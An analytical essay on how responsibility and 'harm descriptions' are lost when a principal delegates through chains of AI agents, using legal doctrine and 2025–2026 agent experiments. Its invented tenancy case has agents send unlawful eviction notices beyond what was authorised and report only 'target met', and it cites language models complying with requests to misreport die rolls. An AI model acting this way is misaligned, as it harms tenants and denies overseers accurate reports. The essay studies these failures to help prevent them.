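An action *a* belongs to D if it fits the meaning of the request (m), rests on permitted evidence (e), follows a permitted procedure (p), and lies within the authority the institution has given (i). In one example, an agent has to rebook an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. The agent can act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra fare is below a cap, but it needs approval for an international flight.

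Agents often can't be certain that an action passes, so Armesto and Kolb add a version in which the required confidence rises with what is at stake:

```
D′ = { a : Pr[ m(a) and e(a) and p(a) and i(a) ] ≥ α(R(a)) }
```

Here R(a) measures the severity of the action, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. An agent that was 90 per cent sure it had permission might reformat a spreadsheet but not send a notice to leave.

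Armesto and Kolb's proposal suits the problem of descriptions because it includes an action's operation, object, tool and time, and the role of whoever performs it, rather than treating the action as a piece of text. Drafting a letter can therefore be permitted while sending the same letter is forbidden. They also show that a sequence of actions can break a rule even when every step complies with it. For example, an employee may be allowed to draft payments and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment.

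A manager who ratified "agents may write to tenants" would have authorised thousands of possible letters without intending any particular one. Whether her rule would have stopped the notices depends on the descriptions it used. A check on the recipient and the mail function would have let all five through. A rule that required her approval for "any message affecting a tenant's right to stay" would have caught them if the system could recognise such messages. The three subagents' steps also need to be checked as a sequence, since each might pass on its own. Armesto and Kolb propose a framework and ways to test it but report no experiment yet, so nobody knows how well agents would recognise the boundary.

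### Side effects the principal saw coming

A principal can know that something will happen without authorising or intending it. Murder in English law requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury, so the courts have had to decide when a jury may infer intention from such knowledge. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who struck a hard surface and died. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that a jury in such a case may find intention only if death or serious injury was a *virtual certainty* as a result of the defendant's actions, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he appreciated this. The trial judge had told the jury that a "substantial risk" was enough, so the Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for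 manslaughter.

The word "find" leaves it unclear whether foresight of a virtual certainty is intention or only evidence of it. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), where young men had thrown a non-swimmer off a bridge into a river, the Court of Appeal treated it as evidence but admitted that the difference was small in practice. That reading fits the distinction between means and side effects. Still, Bob can say little in his defence, because he is certain that his garage fire will destroy Alice's car, and a court might reasonably treat him as severely as if he had intended to destroy it.

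The manager's foresight is weaker. Suppose she did tell a colleague in February that some tenants would leave, because people that far behind usually do. "Usually" is well short of virtual certainty. She also foresaw the event under a mild description. She expected tenants to leave, as people in debt sometimes do for their own reasons, but she didn't expect her agents to tell them they had to.

This can change with experience. If she reads the letters in April and then gives the orchestrator the same instruction for the next quarter, with the same settings, she might be close to certain that it will tell people to leave, and she can no longer call the departures a surprise.

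*Recklessness* requires less foresight than virtual certainty. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords held that, for criminal damage, a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and, in the circumstances known to him, it is unreasonable to take that risk. Two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop. They expected the fire to go out on the concrete, but it spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The Lords quashed their convictions because the boys could not be reckless about a risk they had not noticed.

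Whether the manager was reckless depends on which risk she was aware of. Knowing that software sometimes makes mistakes is too general to make her reckless. If a neighbouring landlord had told her that the same product threatened his tenants with eviction, she would have known of the risk under a harm description. Even a small risk could be unreasonable to take, because she could have reduced it by adding "do not tell anyone to leave" to her instruction. If the possibility never occurred to her, she was not reckless, though she may have been negligent.

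### Avoiding knowledge

Some principals would have foreseen a harm if they had not taken steps to remain ignorant. The United States Supreme Court considered such a case in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied everything except the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where SEB's products carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any American patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's, and he missed SEB's patent.

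The law required Pentalpha to have known that the sales it encouraged infringed a patent. The Court held that *wilful blindness* could take the place of this knowledge, and gave two conditions:

1. *The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.*
2. *The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.*

The second condition separates wilful blindness from recklessness, which requires only that a person knows of a risk and takes it anyway. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that courts should not substitute one for the other. He is right that the two differ, because a person who refuses to look may strongly suspect something that turns out to be false. The better defence of the doctrine is that someone who arranges his own ignorance should not be able to use it as an excuse.

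A vague instruction does not meet these conditions merely by being vague. Kolt notes that principals sometimes leave instructions open on purpose, because the agent may be better placed to decide and nobody can list every contingency. Also, when the manager typed her sentence, the orchestrator had not yet chosen its means, so there was no fact about the notices for her to avoid learning. Pentalpha's lawyer, by contrast, could have found the patent because it already existed.

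The problem of timing does not arise in two kinds of case. First, the manager may strongly suspect something about how the product behaves, such as that it evicts people whenever it has an arrears target. That was already true or false when she gave the instruction. Second, she may avoid facts as they arise. If the orchestrator offers to show its plan before it starts and she turns the preview off because she fears what it will contain, she has deliberately avoided learning. Leaving a report unread because she is busy is not deliberate avoidance, even if the result for the tenants is the same.

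Vague wording could itself be such a step. Suppose the orchestrator asks, "May I contact tenants about leaving?" and she replies, "Just get it to eight." She has been told the harmful description and has chosen words that neither permit nor forbid it. If she also strongly suspected what would follow, she would come close to satisfying both conditions. Wilful blindness would then substitute for knowledge of the notices, but it would not by itself show that she intended them. That would still depend on whether her plan needed people to leave.

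### The manager's remaining descriptions

The table applies these tests to a manager who never considered how the number would fall, had no warning about the product and did nothing to avoid learning more. Only "cutting arrears from 12 to 8" was part of her plan.

| Description of what the agents did | Did she authorise it? | Did she foresee it? | What would make her more answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
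| Calling a mail function five times | Yes, as incidental to sending letters | Not in those terms | Nothing, since there is no harm under this description |
| Warning tenants in arrears | Yes, if the warning was about the debt | Perhaps | Telling the agents to frighten people |
| Ranking tenants by how likely they were to leave | No | No | Supplying data that was useful only for this |
| Giving notice without a court order | No | No | Knowing that the product ignored housing law |
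| Telling five tenants something untrue | No | No | Approving the letters without checking them |
| Driving four tenants from their homes | No | At most as a vague possibility | Repeating the instruction after seeing the result |
| Driving four disabled tenants from their homes | No | No | Hiding the benefit records from herself so as not to learn who would go |

In the last row, the manager may have had a good reason to keep the benefit records from the agents, such as the tenants' privacy. Keeping the agents ignorant would not show that she was avoiding the information herself, and she may well have known which tenants received disability benefit. If she knew this and foresaw evictions, she could also have foreseen that any eviction was likely to affect disabled people.

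### Experiments on people who delegate dishonesty

People had reasons to delegate unpleasant choices long before AI agents existed. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Hamman and colleagues suggest that people may delegate partly to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behaviour. However, the experiments tested selfishness rather than lying, and the agents were humans who made their own choices.

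In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) examined lying and varied how much of it the principal had to spell out. In their first study, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen, and each reported roll paid its value in cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35. Reporting ten sixes paid 60 cents, so the most anyone could gain by cheating was 25 cents.

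One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had to instruct a simple program. Some wrote rules, stating which number to report for each possible roll. Others picked one of three sets of examples to train the program, in which the reports were accurate, sometimes too high or always six. The last group gave it a goal by setting a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, with 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose to report the rolls themselves instead, and about half delegated. The rates were much the same in both studies:

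| How people reported | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through rules | 75% |
| Through examples | 50% |
| Through a goal | 15% |

To cheat, people who wrote rules had to enter a false number, as in "if the roll is 1, report 6", whereas people who set a goal with the dial never had to mention a false report. Köbis and colleagues think that not having to mention it makes cheating easier on the conscience, and the large drop in honesty from rules to goals supports them. They had not expected honesty to fall from 95 per cent among people who reported for themselves to 75 per cent among those who wrote rules. That drop needs another explanation, because people who wrote rules had to describe the lie exactly.

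The dial figure also depends on how the researchers counted. They classed participants as honest only if they set the dial to "maximize accuracy", and treated each of the five middle positions as partial cheating. A person who set the dial at random would have counted as honest one time in seven, or about 14 per cent of the time, close to the observed 15 per cent. Random settings are unlikely to fully explain the results, because the main results held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the numbers reported instead of these categories, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial to refer only to profit. But the 15 per cent figure is not a reliable measure of how many people wanted an honest result.

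Most people now instruct AI agents in ordinary language, which can be as vague as a dial or as exact as a rule. In a third study, 390 principals wrote instructions for the die-roll task. They said they had asked for some cheating in about 25 per cent of the instructions, which is close to the rate for rules and far below the rate for the dial. Independent readers found such requests in 40 per cent. So the chance to be vague did not by itself produce the extreme rates seen with the dial. The principals' and readers' figures may differ because principals understated their dishonesty or because readers saw requests that nobody meant to make.

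How agents respond to instructions also affects what a principal can foresee. When principals asked for full cheating, human agents complied in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases across the die-roll task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, even though refusing cost them money. Language models complied in about 95 per cent of cases in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which newer models have since overtaken, so these rates may no longer hold. The most effective safeguard was to add "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances" to the principal's message. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well. A principal who wants to exclude a description may therefore need to name it, which makes a principal who knew of the risk and did not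 name it harder to excuse.

These experiments are good evidence that people request more dishonesty when they can do so without describing it, but they do not show that people choose vague instructions to stay ignorant. Köbis and colleagues assigned participants to use rules, examples or a goal, so no participant chose which kind of instruction to give. The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when they could use examples or a goal, but this did not happen in the second study.

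The position of the dial also does not show what a participant intended. The rolls were fixed, so the only way to increase profit was to misreport them. Anyone who understood this and turned the dial to get more money planned to misreport, even though the dial did not use the word "lie". A participant who took "maximize profit" to mean "do as well as the rules allow" would have chosen the same setting without intending a false report. Köbis and colleagues asked many questions about moral emotions afterwards but found no clear pattern in the answers.

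Another experiment could offer participants a free preview of the program's ten reports before they set the dial. Those who saw a row of sixes and left the dial alone would have known what the program would report. Those who declined to look would be closer to Pentalpha, especially if they had already told the experimenter what they expected to see.

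## How descriptions are lost between one agent and the next

The manager of the 40 flats typed one sentence, and five tenants got letters that she had never seen. Between the two lay a *decomposition chain*, the series of handoffs from a principal's instruction to the last act that carries it out. In the invented case, the texts might have read like this:

| Who receives the text | What it reads |
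|---|---|
| Orchestrator, from the manager | Cut the number of tenants in arrears from 12 to 8 by 31 March. |
| First subagent | Extract the payment records. List every tenant in arrears, with flat number and sum owed. |
| Orchestrator, from the first subagent | 12 tenants in arrears. List attached. |
| Second subagent | Rank the 12 tenants on the attached list by how likely each is to leave if warned. |
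| Orchestrator, from the second subagent | Ranking attached, most likely first. |
| Third subagent | Write to the highest-ranked five on the attached list. Tell them they must leave within 14 days. |
| Orchestrator, from the third subagent | Five notices sent. No delivery failures. |
| Manager | 8 tenants now in arrears. Target met before the deadline. |

Each text is clear enough for its reader to do the next job, but none contains the description "giving notice without a court order". That is a *harm description*, a true description that would lead anyone who read it to recognise the act as harmful. Harm descriptions can be missing from a chain for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

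### Purposes and limits that do not go down

The third subagent doesn't know that the manager wants fewer tenants in arrears, so it can't ask whether a reminder about the debt would do instead. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build AI agents, describes a system with the same weakness. Each call to a subagent starts a new conversation containing only what the orchestrator writes, though files in the shared workspace remain. The orchestrator is told to "Include relevant context" and has to judge what is relevant.

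A subagent may also infer the wrong person's purpose. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the principal from the delegator, who assigns an agent its task. The third subagent's delegator is the orchestrator. The subagent can infer from its instruction only that somebody wants five people out, which the manager may not want.

Suppose she had added, "No tenant may be told to leave without a court order." The orchestrator might omit this from the third subagent's instruction, or it might keep the words but change what they require. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second kind of loss. A reviewer finds that nobody may send a summary to a vendor without security approval, and that the approval is missing. The next handoff calls the approval a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The receiving agent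 acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway. In the tenancy case, "No letter may go out until a court has made an order" could become "Court paperwork to follow." A search for the word "court" would miss the change, because the word appears in both texts.

Sun and colleagues break a limit of this kind into four parts: the instruction to stop, the unmet condition, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. For the letters, these might be "do not send", "no court order", "the court" and "send an ordinary payment reminder". If the handoff keeps only the unmet condition, the third subagent can describe its act as giving notice without a court order and still not treat that as a reason to stop. In their experiments, restoring the instruction to stop in a damaged handoff prevented far more forbidden actions than restoring the unmet condition.

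### Findings that do not come up

Suppose the payment records include a note that two of the 12 tenants have offered to pay in instalments. The first subagent reads the note but returns only flat numbers and sums owed, as instructed. One of the two tenants later appears among the top five. The letter to him tells someone who has offered to pay that he must leave, but only the first subagent had the information to describe it that way.

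Descriptions are also lost in the reports at the end of the chain. The orchestrator learns from the report "Five notices sent" that tenants have received notice, but it tells the manager only that eight tenants are in arrears and that the agents met the target, which fully answers what she asked.

Nobody in this chain hid anything. In the scandals that *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity* (Simon 2004) describes, by contrast, facts stayed with subordinates because their superiors preferred not to know them. Before the Watergate burglary, for example, the treasurer of Richard Nixon's re-election committee asked the finance chairman why Gordon Liddy, who was planning the burglary, wanted $83,000. The chairman replied, "I do not want to know and you do not want to know."

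Simon also discusses a less blatant case. In 2001 the energy company Enron asked its law firm, Vinson & Elkins, to look into a complaint about its accounts. The lawyers chose not to question the accountants' judgments. They also treated the board's approval of the disputed deals as conclusive and chose not to interview board members about how well they had understood them. But management and the board had relied heavily on what they took to be the law firm's approval, so each party could point to another's report.

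When an orchestrator asks for a report with only two columns, other information is left out without anyone choosing to stay ignorant. If the manager had picked that format because she feared what a third column would reveal, she would be closer to wilful blindness. If the format came with the product, the loss was unintended, but the tenant with the instalment offer received the same letter either way.

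### One description in place of another

The second subagent ranked tenants by how likely each was to leave if warned. The third subagent received the phrase "the highest-ranked five". Both descriptions pick out the same people, so the letters go to the right tenants, but a reader can't tell from the phrase what the ranking measured and might assume that these five owed the most.

As with Oedipus and the stranger, a new description can preserve who is meant without preserving what anyone knows about them.

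The loss is hard to notice because the task succeeds. The letters reach the intended people, and someone who checked the five names against the five addresses would find no mistake. *AppSci-Bench* contains a similar case in programming, where an orchestrator knows the exact names of the data fields that a program must return but paraphrases them for the subagent that writes it. If the paraphrase drops a field name, the subagent cannot recover it, but the finished program fails its test, which shows that something went wrong.

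### Harms that belong only to the whole

The second subagent ranked the tenants, and the third sent five letters. Together they singled out the tenants who would give in most easily and got them to leave by telling them something untrue, though neither subagent did this alone. No handoff contained this description, so no handoff lost it. Copying every text word for word would not have supplied it unless someone read the instruction for the ranking next to the instruction for the letters. The orchestrator was the only agent that could have done so, because it wrote both.

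In *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting*, Hormio imagines a ring of three spies. Aja knows the target, Katya the method, and Shea the time and place, while the mission's organiser is in a coma. Hormio suggests that the ring knows *how* to carry out the assignment, since its members can meet and do it, but not *what* the assignment is. Shea might have refused if she had known the target and the method, and the organiser may have divided the information to prevent that. A system of agents can divide information in the same way simply because smaller tasks are easier.

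Some harms emerge only over time. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had agents play small text games with hidden rules. In one setup, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. A rule that takes several games to notice tends not to reach the notes, because no single agent has seen enough games to work it out. Liu tested game rules, not harms, but the difficulty seems general. If the manager sent the same instruction every quarter and a few disabled tenants left each time, the year's work might clear the building of them. An agent that handled one quarter and inherited a short summary of the others could easily miss the pattern.

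In the original case, none of the agents ever had the information about the disability benefit, so better hand-offs would not have helped. This is what *AppSci-Bench* calls an *elicitation gap*, in which the orchestrator never obtained the information. In a *hand-off loss*, the orchestrator had the information but passed it to no subagent. In an *implementation error*, the subagent received it and still got the work wrong.

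### Divided knowledge in human organisations

Large organisations divided knowledge in these ways long before software did. In *Moral Responsibility in the Age of Bureaucracy* (Michigan Law Review, 1992), David Luban, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman asked how responsible someone is for taking part in a large project that turns out to be immoral or illegal. Such a person may not know how subordinates will carry out an order, what superiors are planning, or what the work will lead to. They argued that people in this position should still try to find out what is going on and report potential problems to their superiors.

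Dividing the work matters less when everybody knows what it is for. Skerker (2013), in *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual Moral Responsibility in Organizations*, points out that each senator who stabbed Julius Caesar wanted him dead and joined the group to kill him. "Assassinating Caesar" therefore describes what each of them did, even one who inflicted only a small wound. In a compartmentalised organisation, orders and job descriptions link many different contributions, and few members, if any, know everything they are helping to do. Skerker holds that a member is responsible for the collective action only if he intended to contribute to that particular action, though people high in the hierarchy may share responsibility for what their orders led subordinates to do. Unlike Caesar's assassins, the third subagent did not know what larger action it was contributing to, but the manager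 gave the order that started the work and so may share responsibility for the result.

Hormio borrows the philosopher Holly Smith's term *benighting act* for an earlier failure that leaves someone ignorant when they later do something wrong. Hormio argues that inside organisations one person can commit the benighting act and another the wrong that follows. For example, an electronics company switches to a new factory in a hurry, and some of its toasters have loose wires. Sharon, its sales representative, has failed to read an internal memo about the problem. She sells the toasters to Violet, who buys for a chain of shops and had no way of knowing. Violet is not to blame for her ignorance, but Sharon may be to blame for both her own ignorance and Violet's. In the tenancy case, writing "the highest-ranked five" was the benighting act, or at least one of them. Tracing the ignorance to that phrase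 is useful even if nobody can blame software for writing it.

Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that not knowing that a description applies to one's action is an excuse only if the ignorance is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake is still at fault if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Thompson also thinks that individual faults, even when all of them are found, often add up to less than the harm the organisation did. He therefore wants organisations to appoint specific people to monitor how the work is divided and change it when necessary.

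It is harder to say who has the duty to find out when the chain is made of software. A clerk with doubts can ask someone in another department or remember what happened last year. A subagent that starts a new conversation with one instruction has nobody to ask unless its designer has provided a way. The duty must therefore fall mainly on people, in this case the manager and the company that built the product. They have one advantage over the head of a bureaucracy, because software can keep every handoff word for word, while clerks' informal conversations are not recorded.

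### An argument for a built-in bias

So far the losses could be accidents of one badly run chain. There is also an argument that handoffs tend to leave out harm descriptions even when every agent writes them with care:

1. *Space in a handoff is limited, so its writer includes what the next agent needs for its task and leaves out most of the rest.*
2. *What an agent needs for its task is a description of what to do and perhaps of what that is for, which is a stretch of the means-end order.*
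3. *An unintended harm is neither an end nor a means, so its description lies beside that order.*
4. *Handoffs therefore tend to leave out descriptions of unintended harms.*

The third step is true by definition, so the argument depends on the first two. Its conclusion covers only *unintended* harms. The description "telling five tenants to leave" is part of the means-end order, and the third subagent could not have done its job without it. That description therefore reached the subagent intact, while the fact that there was no court order was lost. If the argument is right, a chain should pass on the description of an intended harm quite accurately, at least as far as the agent that has to carry it out.

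The first step assumes that whoever writes a handoff can tell what the next agent needs. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), which tests how well language models write instructions for several agents at once, gives reason to doubt this. Models left out shared background that a role needed and sent material to roles that had no use for it. The unneeded material might reduce the bias, because an agent may learn from it about a harm that a more accurate handoff would have left out.

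An orchestrator may reduce this loss by passing on the purpose as well as the task, but the purpose has to be the right one, and it doesn't include the facts that make an act harmful. If the third subagent had read "The manager wants the overdue rent", it might have proposed a reminder. But a second subagent working towards "eight by 31 March" would only have had more reason to put the tenants most likely to leave at the top. And nobody would have learned of the offer to pay in instalments from knowing that the manager wanted the rent.

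An agent may also rediscover what an earlier handoff left out. Housing law is public, so a subagent that can search the web could find out what a valid notice requires before writing one. It could not find the instalment offer by searching the web, because the offer appears only in payment records that the subagent may not be able to open. Rediscovery therefore works best for general knowledge, which is useful because many harm descriptions depend on a general rule.

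An agent may recognise the harm from its own part of the work. If it is ordered to tell five people that they must leave within 14 days, and it knows even a little about tenancies, it might stop and ask about a court. But an agent that only has to extract payment records would see nothing alarming. Agents are therefore more likely to notice the harm when a single step does most of it than when it comes from the steps together.

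The reply I find hardest for the argument to meet is not about any particular agent.

The argument's second step describes a habit in writing handoffs, not a necessity. Whether an agent "needs" to know about a missing court order depends on whether its job includes staying within the law. A designer could give every handoff a field for conditions that must hold before the agent acts. Agents would then pass the court order requirement down the chain, even though it does nothing to lower arrears. The argument gives good reason to expect a bias when whoever writes a handoff thinks only of the task, but it cannot show how large the bias is or how much of it a better form would remove.

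### Three meanings of "systematically"

A long chain of delegation doesn't have to lose harm descriptions. If each handoff attaches the manager's instruction and every earlier text in full, the chain keeps every description it has ever contained, however long it gets. People who worry about delegation sometimes claim that long chains systematically lose harm descriptions. If they mean that every long chain does, this example refutes the claim. No number of experiments could establish that claim, since it covers designs that nobody has tried.

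A more modest claim is that longer chains lose more descriptions on average. To test it, researchers would have to give the same task to chains of different lengths, with the same model and the same limit on the size of each handoff. Independent readers would then report which descriptions they could recover from the last text. Comparing long and short chains that companies already use would not be enough, because people may use long chains for harder jobs.

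The claim might instead be that chains lose harm descriptions *more often than other descriptions*. Testing this requires comparing descriptions within the same handoff. Suppose the records note that one tenant is disabled and that another has a parking permit, and neither fact helps with the task. If both facts disappear equally often, chains drop whatever falls outside the means-end order, whether or not it bears on harm. The argument for a built-in bias predicts this result. It implies that harm descriptions are lost more often than instructions, but not more often than other facts that don't help with the task.

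The comparison could come out either way. Developers train many models to notice harm, so a model might relay the disability and omit the permit. But Liu cites mathematical models of chains in which each learner sees only its predecessor's output, and these predict that the information passed along shifts towards what the learners already expected. An unexpected harm would then tend to be lost, though so would any other unexpected detail.

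Either the second or the third claim can also be true without the other. A chain might lose all kinds of description at the same rate and lose more of them as it grows. Or most harm descriptions might be lost at the first handoff and no more after that.

### The arithmetic of survival

If each handoff keeps a description with probability r, the probability that it survives n handoffs is:

```
P(n) = r × r × ... × r = r^n
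```

| Chance of surviving one handoff | After 3 handoffs | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 35% | 12% |

These values of r are only illustrations. They show how a chain can lose most of its descriptions even though each handoff looks quite good on its own.

The formula also shows why some harm descriptions are easily lost. "Giving notice without a court order" requires two facts, that the letter is a notice and that no court has made an order. If each fact has a 95 per cent chance of surviving a handoff, independently of the other, each has a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten handoffs, but the chance that both survive is only 36 per cent. In general, a description that adds a fact to a shorter one is never more likely to survive than the shorter one.

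The formula assumes that r is the same for every description and every handoff. If half the descriptions always survive and the other half survive each handoff with probability 0.9, the average for the first handoff is 0.95. After ten handoffs, 67 per cent remain, rather than the 60 per cent the formula gives, because as fragile descriptions are lost, a growing share of those left are durable. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the loss from starting work with a summary instead of the full material, after allowing for the fact that long material is itself harder to use. In that model the loss never rises as the summary gets longer, provided that a longer summary can hold everything a shorter one can. So r should tend to rise with the length of the handoff. But an agent given all the material may overlook a court order on page 40.

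The formula also assumes that a description never comes back. If an agent that lacks it has a probability s of rediscovering it at each step, the chance that it is present changes from one handoff to the next as follows:

```
P(n+1) = r P(n) + s (1 − P(n))
```

With r at 0.9 and s at only 0.05, the chance after ten handoffs is 46 per cent instead of 35. It never falls below a third, however long the chain, because rediscoveries eventually balance losses.

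A third assumption is that each agent works only from the text just before it. Liu found that most of the loss in the game chains came from summarising summaries, and that notes of the same length recovered much of it when their writers could consult the full record. If every handoff used the original record, a description with r at 0.9 would have a 90 per cent chance of appearing in the tenth handoff, the same as in the first. The tenancy case falls in between, because the orchestrator keeps the reports it receives. A description's chance of getting through then depends on the number of handoffs on its route rather than the number of agents in the system. If r is 0.9, the instalment offer had an 81 per cent chance of reaching the third subagent by a route of two handoffs, but would have had a 66 per cent chance if it had to go through the ranking, which takes four.

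A description can also survive in part. "Court paperwork to follow" still mentions a court, so a researcher who counted mentions would record a higher r than one who counted the handoffs that still forbade sending the letters. The formula doesn't apply to a harm that comes only from the whole and not from any part, whatever the value of r, because there was no description of that harm at the start to pass on.

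## What experiments with chains of AI agents have measured

The survival formula depends on r, the chance that a description survives one handoff. To estimate r, researchers have to follow particular facts through a chain of agents and count how many arrive. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, did this with agents working for an imaginary bank. Two other 2026 studies compared the results of a team of agents with those of one agent doing the whole job, rather than tracking what the agents passed on.

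### What the bank's agents found and did not pass on

Li and Wang had language models act as analysts at a retail bank, dealing with customers under the bank's rules on money laundering. The right decision usually depended on a fact that an agent could discover by questioning the customer or looking up records. In one scenario, for example, the right decision changes if a holding company's stake falls from 26 to 24 per cent. Li and Wang generated 100 cases from five scenarios and ran them under three arrangements:

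- A single agent handled the customer from first contact to final decision.
- Three agents formed a pipeline. One spoke to the customer, one did research and one decided, and each saw only the summary that the agent before it had written.
- An orchestrator gave assignments to subagents with limited tools, and saw only their reports.

The agents had the bank's full rules and a warning in their instructions that whoever received their summary or report would see nothing else. A program then looked for preset words in every handoff between the agent that discovered a fact and the agent that had to act on it, and counted the fact as lost if any handoff lacked them. The table covers cases in which a fact had to pass through two handoffs in either kind of chain.

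| Model | Lost by single agent | Lost in pipeline | Lost with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

These are findings that never reached the agent that needed them, like the tenant's offer to pay in instalments. The orchestrator arrangement was better at discovering such facts. With Qwen, it found them in 27 of 100 episodes, compared with 16 for the single agent. But it then lost them in 22 of those 27, so the deciding agent had fewer facts to work with than if it had done everything itself.

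Qwen lost 31 of 42 facts in the two kinds of chain and gpt-4.1-mini lost 2 of 48, a difference too large to be luck. The differences between the pipeline and the orchestrator are much less certain. With gpt-4.1-mini, each lost one fact. With Qwen, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if both arrangements lost facts equally often, and even that calculation treats the cases as independent, although all of them are variants of five scenarios. The appendix reports fewer total discoveries for gpt-4.1-mini in the two kinds of chain than the main results report for the two-handoff cases alone, so at least one set of counts must be wrong.

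The zeros for the single agent follow from the definition, because an agent that hands nothing over cannot lose anything in a handoff, though it can still find a fact and overlook it. A fairer comparison would be how many customers each arrangement dealt with correctly, but the models succeeded too rarely for this to be informative. Only 8 of 596 episodes ended with the task done, no critical rule broken and the right decision about whether to refer the case upwards. Nearly half of the episodes reached the 25-step limit. Neither model was among the strongest of its time, and Li and Wang say they have not shown the effect in frontier models or outside banking.

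Searching for set words can also misclassify summaries. It would count the fact as lost if a summary conveyed it in other words, and as kept if a summary mentioned it only to dismiss it.

### Facts that clear a customer

In one of the five scenarios, a company has a hidden owner whom the bank must screen and report. In another, a customer has the same name as a *politically exposed person*, someone whose public position calls for extra checks, but his date of birth and nationality show that he is somebody else. In the orchestrator arrangement with Qwen, the agents discovered the hidden owner in 10 of 25 episodes but lost that fact in 8 of the 10, so nobody screened the owner. They discovered the mismatch in 16 of 25 episodes but lost it in 14 of the 16, so an innocent customer came under suspicion.

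Comparing the two loss rates, 80 and 88 per cent, isn't quite the right test of the claim that chains lose harm descriptions more often than other descriptions. The rates give no sign that chains are especially likely to lose facts pointing to a customer's wrongdoing, but the clearing fact also belongs to a harm description, because without it nobody can see that the bank is reporting an innocent man. To test the claim, Li and Wang would have needed a third fact that mattered to nobody, like the parking permit in the tenancy records.

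The results also complicate the argument for a built-in bias, which predicts that handoffs leave out what the next agent doesn't need for its task. The deciding agent needed both facts to apply the bank's rules, but Qwen's handoffs usually left them out. A weak model may therefore lose harm descriptions because it writes poor summaries, regardless of where those descriptions fall in the means-end order.

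### Fitting the survival formula

Over two handoffs the formula gives r², so r is the square root of the share that survived.

| Model and arrangement | Survived two handoffs | Implied r | Predicted to survive ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, pipeline | 7 of 16 | 0.66 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, orchestrator | 4 of 26 | 0.39 | less than 0.1% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, pipeline | 29 of 30 | 0.98 | 84% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, orchestrator | 17 of 18 | 0.97 | 75% |

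Nobody ran a chain of ten handoffs, so the last column only shows what the formula implies. Its values are also very sensitive to small counts. A 95 per cent confidence interval for one loss in 18 extends to a loss rate of about 27 per cent. At that rate, r would be 0.85 and about 20 per cent of facts would survive ten handoffs.

These counts also don't test the formula, since some value of r will fit any single survival rate exactly. The study shows that two handoffs can lose many descriptions, but not how the loss grows with the length of the chain, so it gives only limited support to the claim that longer chains lose more descriptions on average.

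*PerspectiveGap* offers a rough comparison for instructions passed down a chain. For two pieces of handoff instructions, each in two system designs, the 27 models on average left out the piece 7.6 to 17 per cent of the time when an agent needed it. That would put r between 0.83 and 0.92, well above Qwen's values and below those for gpt-4.1-mini.

### Harmless instructions with harmful results

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, studied harms that an agent could often detect by looking at the screen. They wrote 300 tasks with harmless instructions for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In one task, a teacher asks the agent to insert feedback from a file into a student's essay, but the file contains abuse. In another, a user with an unreliable internet connection asks it to run a command recommended in an email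 from the IT department, and the command deletes a system file.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a harmful result in 73.0 per cent of the tasks when it worked alone. The figure was 92.7 per cent in CoAct-1, a system in which an orchestrator splits the task and a subagent operates the computer. Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run did harm, so these figures overstate the risk in a single run.

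The comparison also changed the models as well as the number of agents, since OpenAI's GPT-5 was the orchestrator and Sonnet only the subagent. With Sonnet in both roles, the results by category work out at 90.7 per cent overall. The team could also take up to 25 actions, against 15 for Sonnet alone, which gave it more opportunity to reach the harmful step. But the higher limit would not explain why Sonnet alone refused 74 of the 300 tasks in all three runs, while the team with Sonnet in both roles did so for only two.

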